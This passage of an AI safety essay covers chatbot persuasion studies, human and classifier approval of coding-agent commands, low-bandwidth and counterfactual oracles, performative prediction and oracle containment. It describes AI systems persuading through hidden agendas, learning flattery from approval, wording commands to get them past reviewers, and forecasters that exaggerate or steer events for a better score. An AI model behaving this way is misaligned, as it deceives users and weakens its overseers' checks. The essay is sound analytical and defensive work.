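The hidden instructions had little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users in that group never saw a mention. Those who saw one still changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark persuades less than a discussion.

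This is fairly reassuring about oracles. Their users choose the subject, so a hidden agenda has few chances to come up. But Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to be subtle and did not train it to persuade. A company that trained a model on how much its users' opinions changed might get a larger effect. It might also lose customers, since users rated even the subtle version as slightly more biased and were less keen to keep using it.

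When people ask for advice, they bring up the subject themselves. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for twenty minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed such a problem reported following the advice. The rate stayed above 60 per cent for high-stakes advice. These self-reports may overstate how often people followed the advice. The advice rarely broke professional safety guidelines, but it brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies. Repeated use may make people slightly more willing to take advice. In *Tailored to you* (2026), users' uptake of a chatbot's advice rose a little from session to session, whether or not the chatbot had personal information about them.

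Some people go further and let the chatbot write their messages. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. They found users who asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and appeared to send them word for word. A few came back and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". About one in 5,600 conversations (0.018 per cent) showed signs that a user had delegated a personal decision to Claude and then acted against their own values. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message may not return to say so.

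Health professionals have been much less willing to use AI drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4 per cent of the replies an AI had drafted to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that clinicians in real-world trials seldom used such drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Clinicians usually know what a good reply would contain and are responsible for sending it, safeguards that may both be missing when someone asks a chatbot what to write to a lover.

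If even some of the allegations in recent US lawsuits against OpenAI are true, a system that only displays text can contribute to deaths. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

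### Influence that nobody selected

A chatbot could have caused any of those alleged harms without aiming at them. A model that has learned to continue text may continue a deluded conversation with more of the same, just as it would continue a recipe. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, the control group's chatbot was instructed only to keep the conversation on hobbies and interests, yet 59.5 per cent of that group later reported following its advice. Text influences people because they read it and act on it, whether or not anything selected the text for that effect.

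Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also built a system that does select for influence. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At each turn the chatbot generated at least twelve replies, the reward model scored them, and the software sent the highest-scoring one. This is the loop Karnofsky sketched for Tallinn, with replies as the actions, change of opinion as the utility function, and "execute" in the last line.

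The selection added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of the open-source models. It raised one small model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had told the models to make false claims. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so the inaccuracy was probably a side effect of packing more claims into each reply.

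Training on users' approval falls between these cases. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or values. A model the researchers had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the riskier reply. Developers who reward a chatbot for approval may therefore unintentionally select for flattery and false certainty, though the data can't show how often this has happened.

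Selecting outputs for their influence on people matters most when people start to resist, as with the planner that would disguise the tunnel route to get it past the dispatcher. If developers keep training a reward model on new conversations, it will learn which replies still influence people who have read a warning about the chatbot. Limiting the system to text doesn't prevent this influence or the kind that nobody selected, and removing the reward model eliminates only the influence it selects for.

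### Approving each action

A coding agent that asks before it acts is close to the tool Karnofsky had in mind. The model outputs a command, such as one that deletes a folder, and the scaffold shows it to the user and waits for approval. *When the Machine Starts to Act*, an author's summary of an article in the journal *Minds and Machines*, argues that this pause between advice and action is valuable because it lets people notice that an action is wrong or premature. That benefit depends on how often people actually notice.

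According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approved 97 per cent of its requests to run a command or take another single action, but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented. The high approval rate for single actions doesn't prove that users were careless, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them its purpose. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers rejected it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent. They rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests.

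An automated classifier, a separate program that judges each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing human approval with the classifier. The testers were also not protecting their own code, which may have made them less careful. But users' habits outside the study suggest a similar problem. A quarter of interactive sessions with the agent start with permission requests switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve everything in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that users allow more as they gain experience. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examined how software practitioners make these decisions, reports that repeated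 approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

People also rely too much on AI when they have a single question to answer and time to think. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered difficult questions after seeing an AI model's two most likely answers. They adopted the model's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when the model was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), wrong advice led people to stop admitting that they didn't know. Their answers were more often incorrect, and they were more confident in them. Rewarding accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer better, but only partly solved the problem.

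Human approval can be a real barrier when the person has few decisions to make, a reason to care about them and some way to judge them. A dispatcher who reviews one new route each morning may meet these conditions, but one who must confirm every turn of every van will soon start approving turns without checking them, especially because each delay costs the firm money.

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's test were also easy cases, because nobody had worded them to get past the tester. If developers trained an agent on whether users approved its commands, training would favour wording that gets approval. An agent with a harmful plan could then be harder to catch than the 13.6 per cent suggests.

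### Picking from a fixed list

If people can't reliably judge free text, designers can restrict the output further. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) modeled a worst-case oracle that is arbitrarily intelligent and gets its highest possible reward for escaping. They also assumed that at least one message would lead people to release it. If the oracle could write free text, it would send that message. They proposed a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only pick from a fixed list of answers. Designers leave out of this list any answer that might lead to the oracle's release, and in the extreme case the list contains only "yes" and "no".

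Suppose the list names eleven companies, and people want to know which one's shares will do best next week. A week later they rank the companies by performance, and the oracle earns (11 − *r*)/10, where *r* is the rank of the company it picked. It earns 1 for picking the best company, 0.5 for the sixth and 0 for the last.

Some questions, such as which of several research projects is most promising, have no answer that people can look up afterwards. For these, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with another project drawn at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one. People's judgement of this can be entirely subjective.

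The reward must depend on one answer at a time, because an oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions might give answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Using several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits (one of 32 answers), but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. But if they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both are rewarded when that message gets them released.

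### What the number of bits limits

A choice among *k* options carries log₂ *k* bits, so *n* such choices carry *n* log₂ *k* bits and can form *k*ⁿ different sequences. For example, twenty yes/no answers carry 20 bits and can form 1,048,576 sequences.

| Channel | Bits | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty yes/no answers | 20 | about 1 million |
| Seven replies, each chosen from twelve drafts | 25 | about 36 million |
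| Twenty answers from a list of 32 | 100 | about 10³⁰ |
| One reply of 200 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 | up to 1,993 | up to 10⁶⁰⁰ |

The second row describes an average conversation in which the reward model selected replies for persuasion. The last row is an upper limit, since most strings of 200 words are nonsense. But one paragraph of free text still leaves a system far more choice than a day of yes/no questions.

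The number of possible answer sequences limits how much the oracle can raise the probability of any outcome, however intelligent it is. If someone secretly replaced the oracle with a coin and reported each flip as its answer, twenty flips would have one chance in 1,048,576 of matching whatever the oracle would have answered. If the oracle's answers would lead to a disaster with probability *q*, the coin's would therefore lead to one with probability at least *q*/2²⁰. So if the probability of disaster with the coin is *p*, *q* can be at most 2²⁰ × *p*. For *n* questions with *k* possible answers each, the limit is *k*ⁿ × *p*.

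If random answers would cause a disaster one time in a trillion, twenty yes-or-no answers from an oracle would cause one at most about one time in a million, even if the oracle chose them to do so. But if random answers would cause a disaster one time in a thousand, the upper limit on the probability is above 1 and guarantees nothing. This protection therefore works only for questions to which random answers would almost certainly do no harm.

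Limiting the number of answers restricts good outcomes as well as bad ones. If twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one excellent delivery plan among a million, they can also pick out a terrible one, unless people leave the terrible plans off the list or can recognise them. The limit also loosens quickly as people ask more questions. If the dispatcher asks "left or right?" at sixty junctions, the planner can convey 60 bits and is effectively driving the van.

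The number of bits in a system's answer doesn't measure how much depends on each one. A single "yes" can send a van down a street or launch a missile, depending on what people have connected to it. Most of the danger may also be in the options the system chooses between. If another AI has written two plans of a thousand pages each, an oracle that picks one adds only a single bit, but the firm using it is about to carry out a thousand pages that it may not understand.

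The calculation also assumes that people have counted every signal. If an oracle can choose among ten noticeable delays before it says yes or no, each answer can be any of twenty signals instead of two. Twenty answers then carry 86 bits. A designer can prevent this by releasing every answer at a set time.

Rewarding each answer separately is meant to remove the oracle's reason to build up a dangerous message. Limiting the number of answers restricts how many bits the oracle can send, and so what it could achieve if it had such a reason anyway. This limit is more dependable because it holds even if training gave the oracle a goal its designers never intended, but it also means the oracle can give very little help.

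### Answers that a computer can check

Mathematics offers a way to get more help from a system whose outputs are restricted. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, argued that safety researchers should study oracles limited to mathematical problems. They were particularly interested in combining computer algebra systems with theorem provers. A computer algebra system calculates a result, such as an integral, but may contain errors. A theorem prover checks each step of a proof against fixed axioms, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. In 2017, writing a proof in a form that a theorem prover could check was often harder than doing the most rigorous mathematics on paper.

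AI has made very large proofs of this kind possible. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A person reading one line per second, day and night, would need more than six months to read it.

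People can use the result without reading the proof. They write the theorem themselves, and the statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough for mathematicians to confirm that it means what they intend. If the proof-checking software passes on only whether the proof is valid, the user receives a single bit. The system is then a low-bandwidth oracle that can withhold a "yes" but, if the checker works, cannot give a false one. The user still learns a great deal from a "yes" because a valid proof is so hard to produce.

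The output can carry more information if people read the proof. Any theorem with one proof has many, and the system chooses which to output. If a thousand pairs of steps can go in either order, their order alone could carry a thousand bits without affecting the proof's validity. Names and comments could carry more. A shorter proof leaves less room for this information, and mathematicians also want shorter proofs for other reasons. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an outside mathematician, Michael Rubinstein, confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines. At one line per second, it would take about 21 hours to read.

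A system that searches for anything the checker will accept might find a mistake in the checker. Using several independent checkers reduces this risk, because a false proof would have to get past all of them. Sarma and Hay had a related worry, that an AI system with a flawed mathematical oracle inside it might exploit the flaws to give users answers that are hard to verify.

Another result from 2026 was an algorithm that people can run. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, and many computer scientists believed that every method must take exponential time. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in *n*. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm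 on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its own refutation of the old belief ten days later with a machine-checked Lean proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In this case, an AI result soon led to explanations that people could follow.

3-SAT is a problem whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The delivery firm could express its rules as conditions on true-or-false variables, such as whether van 7 visits the hospital before noon. A program can check a proposed schedule against every condition in one pass. But several schedules may satisfy all the conditions, and the check does not show why the solver returned one rather than another. If the firm forgot to rule out driving past the school at closing time, a schedule that passes the check may still send a van past it then.

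A correct proof can also be dangerous. For example, a checker would accept a correct proof that a method efficiently breaks a widely used cipher. The check would confirm that the method works, and the method is dangerous because it works. People can reduce this risk by choosing which theorems to ask for and keeping some answers secret, but they have to foresee which results could do harm.

These restrictions limit what a system outputs but not how it produces its answer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The model that found the 3-SAT algorithm worked without any human input. Both answers are narrow enough to check, but the systems had a good deal of autonomy in searching for them.

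Ngo had guessed that an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis without seeking power. The Lean certificate can't confirm that guess, because it covers only the finished proof, not what Claude did to find it. If a system took over other people's computers to search faster, as Tallinn worried Karnofsky's prediction function might, its proof would still pass every check.

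## Does an AI rewarded for accurate predictions have a reason to steer events?

Unlike the truth of a mathematical claim, whether a forecast comes true can depend on who reads it. If a trusted system announces that a bank will collapse on Friday, depositors may withdraw their money on Thursday and cause the collapse. An AI rewarded only for accuracy can improve its score by learning more about the world, but it might also do so by announcing things that make the world easier to predict.

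Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that a customer is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Most research on scoring forecasts has ignored such effects. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this omission to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which stated that the forecaster cannot influence the event.

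### A forecast of a petrol shortage

Suppose a radio station broadcasts an AI's forecast of the probability *p* that a town's filling stations will run out of fuel by the weekend. The higher the forecast, the more motorists fill their tanks early. After the broadcast, the probability of a shortage is *f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*.

If the station announces a probability *p* that the petrol will run out, the actual probability becomes 0.3 + 0.5*p*. The two are equal only when *p* = 0.6, so 60 per cent is the only forecast that is still correct after people have heard it.

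The station scores the AI by squared error, where lower is better. The error is (1 − *p*)² if the shortage happens and *p*² if it doesn't. The average error is *f*(*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*(*p*))*p*², which simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1*p*.

| Forecast announced | Probability of a shortage | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
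| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A forecaster that minimises expected error therefore announces 1.0. This overstates the risk by 20 percentage points, but it scores better than the honest forecast because it makes the shortage more certain and so easier to predict. It also causes a third more shortages than the honest forecast would. A forecaster scored by log likelihood exaggerates less. Its best announcement is about 0.82, and the petrol then runs out 71 per cent of the time.

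A system gains from this feedback only if its design or training optimises over it by comparing possible forecasts along with the effect each would have on motorists. Suppose the station instead first announces 0, then each month resets the forecast to the shortage rate that followed the previous one. It announces 0.3 in the second month, 0.45 in the third and 0.525 in the fourth, halving the gap to 0.6 each month. This procedure influences the town as much as any other forecaster making the same announcements, but it never selects a forecast because of the shortages that forecast would cause.

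### Honest forecasts and high-scoring forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast like 0.6 performatively stable because it is the best forecast for the world it creates. A forecast like 1.0 is performatively optimal because it has the lowest error after accounting for its own effects. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the world doesn't react too strongly to the forecasts and the error measure is smooth and curved enough. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

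The gap between the stable and optimal forecasts depends on how strongly people react. In Perdomo and colleagues' model of a biased coin, a forecast of ½ + *θ* makes the probability of heads ½ + *μ* + *εθ*. The stable forecast has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − *ε*) and the optimal one has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*). In the petrol example, *μ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.5, which makes the second denominator zero and pushes the optimal forecast to 1.0, 40 percentage points above the stable one. If motorists reacted half as strongly, the stable forecast would be about 0.57 and the optimal one 0.60, a gap of about 3 points.

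When a forecast affects the event more strongly, the honest forecast can get the worst score. If announcing a probability *p* makes the event's actual probability *f*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*, the only honest forecast is 0.5. Its expected squared error is 0.25, while announcing either 0 or 1 gives an error of 0.10. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a similar case, in which methods for finding stable points lead to the point with the highest error.

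Some scoring rules, including squared error and log likelihood, reward forecasters for reporting their true beliefs when forecasts have no influence on events. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) found that when forecasts do have influence, every such rule has situations in which there is exactly one honest forecast and some other forecast scores better. If the world's reaction to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly when it assigns some outcome a probability of zero.

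For yes-or-no questions, designers who know a limit on how strongly people react to a forecast can choose a scoring rule that makes the dishonesty as small as they like. But the rule must reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with it might forecast well near two-thirds and badly near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the dishonesty arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes, scored by squared error. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, and in a quarter of the cases it was more than 0.138 away.

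Chan (2022) warned in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that standard scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating outcomes. In Chan's model of yes-or-no forecasts, which includes audits, a simple class of rules avoids this problem.

Honesty may not be enough either, because more than one forecast can be honest. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run. If it announces a probability *p*, the actual probability of a run becomes *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9). Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent all match the resulting probability, and those of 10 and 90 per cent have the same expected squared error, 0.09. An AI that minimises this error would instead announce that a run is certain, which raises the probability of a run to 94.6 per cent and cuts the expected error to 0.054. The lowest expected error it could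 get from a reassuring forecast is about 0.078.

Repeated retraining doesn't involve that calculation. The forecast drifts towards 10 per cent if it starts below 60 per cent, and towards 90 per cent if it starts above. The newspaper can't detect this by checking forecasts against outcomes, because runs do follow nine in ten of its 90 per cent forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the truth.

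### Training that hides the incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes whether an incentive exists from whether a system responds to it. An incentive exists if some behaviour would improve the system's score. It is revealed if the training method would teach that behaviour, given enough capacity and experience, and hidden otherwise. A system may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

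In the petrol example, the training method determines which of these applies, even with the same score and the same town. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, treats each outcome as fixed and moves the forecast towards it. At a forecast of 1.0, the petrol lasts one week in five, so the corrections lower the forecast on average until it reaches 0.6. Trial and error compares the scores that different forecasts earned. The average error falls by 0.01 for every 0.1 added to the forecast, so this method raises the forecast to 1.0.

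Krueger and colleagues built small tests to find out which training methods reveal an incentive to steer events. In one, a program predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best prediction for each is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable on the next round and therefore easier to predict. A program trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test by predicting close to zero.

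The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Large populations often failed the test. The score was the same, and each copy still learned only from its immediate error, but copies that happened to make the future more predictable scored better and were copied more often. A chain of radio stations could produce the same result by replacing every town's forecaster each year with a copy of its most accurate one.

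In another test, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting raises its reward by half a point on the current step but lowers it by a full point on the next. The researchers rewarded each step on its own, so the program should have learned to defect. Population-based training often produced cooperation instead. Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, led the program to cooperate 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The program usually repeated its last action, so it tended to cooperate when its previous cooperation was raising its reward, and Q-learning attributed the increase to the new action.

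Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this by rotating the programs among copies of the environment, so that when one program acted to improve future rewards, another received them. This worked well in the small tests but not in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training made the system accurate sooner, but readers' interests also shifted faster and further. Rotation would not help with the petrol forecast either, because the forecast changes the event that determines its score, so each forecaster would benefit before moving to another town.

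### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Designers can look for these incentives before training by drawing a causal influence diagram. It has a node for each decision, each relevant fact about the world and each score, with arrows from causes to effects. In the petrol example, an arrow runs from the forecast to the shortage because motorists react to the forecast. The score depends on both the forecast and the shortage, so an arrow runs from each of them to the score.

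In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues used these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. A system has this incentive over a variable if its influence on that variable affects the score it can expect from its best decision. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the score. The path from forecast to shortage to score meets this condition.

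The petrol example confirms that the incentive exists. The best-scoring forecast is 1.0, with an expected error of 0.20. If the station still scored the AI on 1.0 but broadcast 0.6, the probability of a shortage would be 0.6 and the expected error would rise to 0.40. Broadcasting 1.0 instead halves that error by changing what motorists do, so the forecast scores well partly because it makes a shortage more likely.

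A rain forecaster would also score better if it could make rain certain, but its forecasts don't affect the weather. Its diagram therefore has no arrow from forecast to rain, so it has no control incentive. An earlier definition counted such cases, and *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) replaced it because it included events that the system could not bring about. The newer definition also excludes side effects. A rain forecast may empty the beach, but the forecaster has no incentive to empty it if doing so doesn't affect its score.

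The method requires designers to know which variables affect which, and it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. The diagram would look the same if motorists barely listened to the radio. But the method shows where to intervene. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for every click, which gives it an incentive to change users' opinions so that they click more. Designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase its reward, provided that those changes don't affect the separate model's predictions.

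In ordinary supervised learning, a model learns from existing examples with known answers, so a causal influence diagram of the process has no arrow from the model's output to the correct answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) argues that a system trained this way will keep acting as if its answers had no effect on events, even after deployment, when they do. LawZero's Scientist AI is meant to have a similar property, because its training should never use the effects of its deployed answers. A forecaster that learns from events that happen after it publishes its forecasts needs some other way to keep those forecasts from affecting the answers it is trained on.

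### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke prevents people's reactions to an answer from affecting the oracle's reward, because the oracle is never scored on an answer that people see. Someone asks about a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit, and the oracle writes its answer. A random draw then decides whether people will see it. Usually they will, and the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before they read the answer. Occasionally the draw triggers an "erasure", which means that nobody sees the answer. An automatic system instead stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

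Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *S* scores the answer *o* against the true value *F*, and *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle's expected reward is the probability of an erasure times its expected score when one happens. After an erasure, nobody has read *o*, so *F* cannot depend on it, and the best answer is the outcome the oracle expects if nobody reads its answer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) shows the same result with diagrams. When people read the answer, no arrow leads to the reward, and when a machine scores it, no arrow leads from the answer to the world.

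The argument doesn't depend on how intelligent the oracle is or how long its answers are, so the answers can contain much more information than a low-bandwidth oracle's. People do have to keep the scoring system secure, and they should prevent the oracle from learning in advance whether anyone will read its answer. If it learned that someone would, it would have no reason to write anything useful, because it would earn zero whatever it wrote.

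A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if its prediction were not published. If the chance of a petrol shortage is 40 per cent without a radio forecast, the oracle answers 0.4, even if broadcasting that answer would raise the chance to 50 per cent. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the correct counterfactual answer is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published answers could have predicted 10.5 for this company, because publishing that prediction would have raised the profit to exactly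 10.5.

When a forecast serves as a warning, people need to know what would happen without it. Suppose a van's brakes will fail this month with probability 0.9 without a forecast, and a forecast of *p* lowers this to 0.9 − 0.8*p* because mechanics take high forecasts more seriously. A forecaster that minimises squared error on published forecasts would announce 0.5, and the brakes would fail half the time. The counterfactual oracle would announce 0.9, which would lower the risk to 0.18. Its forecast would look badly wrong, but it would prevent far more brake failures than a forecast of 0.5.

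Scoring the oracle is more troubling in this example, because whenever an answer is erased, the firm has to leave the warning unread and let the van drive. It can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The oracle also learns only from erased answers, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, the firm needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. More frequent erasures would speed up learning but withhold more answers.

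The method therefore suits questions that people can ask often and whose answers a machine can score fairly soon. People must also be able to do without the answers sometimes. Stock prices and next week's demand for parcels fit well. Predicting whether a medical treatment will work, an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, is harder. The oracle can learn to do this only if someone still tests the treatment after the oracle's answer is erased. People can rarely arrange such a test for a plan that they would consider only because the oracle recommended it.

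### An oracle with no model of itself

Another way to prevent deliberate steering is to build a system that doesn't represent itself as able to affect anything. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in July 2019 in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. The system would learn to fill in hidden parts of a huge dataset, such as everything on the internet, and build a model of the world from it. That model could include news reports about an AI project in Mexico, but nothing in it would identify that project's AI as the system itself.

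Such a system couldn't treat a question as addressed to it, so people would have to query its model of the world. Byrnes suggested asking for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years. If the system described a scientist combining two therapies, people could try the combination themselves. To keep the system from predicting its own future answers, they could ask for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to an AI oracle. Byrnes thought that a system couldn't manipulate people or try to preserve itself if it didn't know that its calculations took place in the world.

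One commenter agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe, but objected that nobody knew how to build one. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so training for good predictions may produce a self-model whether or not the designers want one. Byrnes conceded that two of his examples of self-unaware systems were wrong or doubtful. Another commenter pointed out that evolution has no self-model, yet produces creatures that preserve themselves and acquire resources. Byrnes replied that selection without foresight can only keep what arises by chance, whereas the extreme disaster scenarios require planning.

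Krueger and colleagues' experiments support the second commenter, at least on a small scale. The program that learned to cooperate with its future self consisted of a single adjustable number, so it was too small to contain a model of itself. It cooperated because the training procedure kept the copies that did. Removing a system's self-model would stop it from planning to influence its readers, but a company could still repeatedly select the forecasters whose influence happened to improve their scores.

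Byrnes soon changed his mind. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, posted that August, he called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary". He proposed instead to fix the training data and its order in advance and freeze the model before anyone asked it a question. He argued that gradient descent would then correct each prediction in hindsight and would not reward the model for making later data easier to predict. He later added that he was less confident in this argument and no longer excited about the approach.

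In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (June 2021), he called his original post bad and said the term "self-awareness" was his biggest mistake in it. He now thought the important question was whether a program performs any step because of that step's expected effects outside the program. He also distinguished prediction from "postdiction", which means guessing something that has already happened but that the model hasn't seen. Language models train by postdiction on existing text, so steering events can't improve their scores.

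Even postdiction can go wrong if people secretly act on the guesses. Byrnes imagined traders who watch a model's predictions of share prices. They buy whenever it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, but do nothing when it predicts a fall. The model is rarely wrong about rises and often wrong about falls, so it gradually stops predicting falls and drifts into self-fulfilling forecasts without planning anything. Byrnes preferred to keep the traders' actions out of the model's data or to tell the model what they had done.

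His larger doubt was whether a pure predictor could reach AGI. He had come to think that AGI would probably require reinforcement learning, with prediction as only one part of the system, so proving that part safe would be a tiny step towards making the whole system safe. In 2022 he added a note to another of his 2019 posts, *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, warning that it contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

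### If the goal is not the score

Armstrong and O'Rourke model their oracle as an agent that maximises the reward they give it. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues make the same assumption when they infer a system's incentives from a diagram. They acknowledge that a frozen model receives no reward after training, but expect it to act as if it were still optimising its training reward. The diagrams and the erasures describe what would earn a good score, which predicts a system's behaviour only if the score is its goal.

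Suppose the petrol forecaster had learned a goal of selling more petrol. It would then have a reason to exaggerate in its published answers, even though they earn zero reward, because motorists hear them. If it could tell which answers would be published, it could answer 0.4 in the hidden cases and 1.0 in the published ones, and still score perfectly because the station scores only the hidden cases. If it could not tell them apart, exaggerating would make its scored answers less accurate, and further training would tend to weaken the goal. But once training stopped, a bad score would no longer change the forecaster.

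Writers disagree about how likely training for prediction is to produce such a goal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that prediction is the easiest known training objective to get a model to adopt as its actual goal, because it is so simple. A critic of Byrnes's 2021 post replied that a model with almost any goal could predict well in order to get through training, and that training might find such a model because it was simple. Byrnes answered that guessing hidden data doesn't require the ability to plan in the real world, so a model without that ability should be simpler still. The critic thought the modelling and searching needed for good predictions might already provide it.

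## Can physical isolation or proof prevent autonomous action?

If designers can't tell which goal a forecaster has learned, they can still isolate it behind physical or software barriers. Complete isolation prevents it from acting on any goal. The delivery planner with the cut cable can't move any vans, however well it plans, but the firm can't get routes from it either. A useful system needs at least one channel to the world, so designers have to decide what to let through and when.

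### Containers for testing

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered oracles, AIs that only answer questions, because making a superintelligent system safe in general had turned out to be harder than expected. They analysed several ways to control an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Even if an oracle is otherwise perfectly isolated, its answers influence the people who read them.

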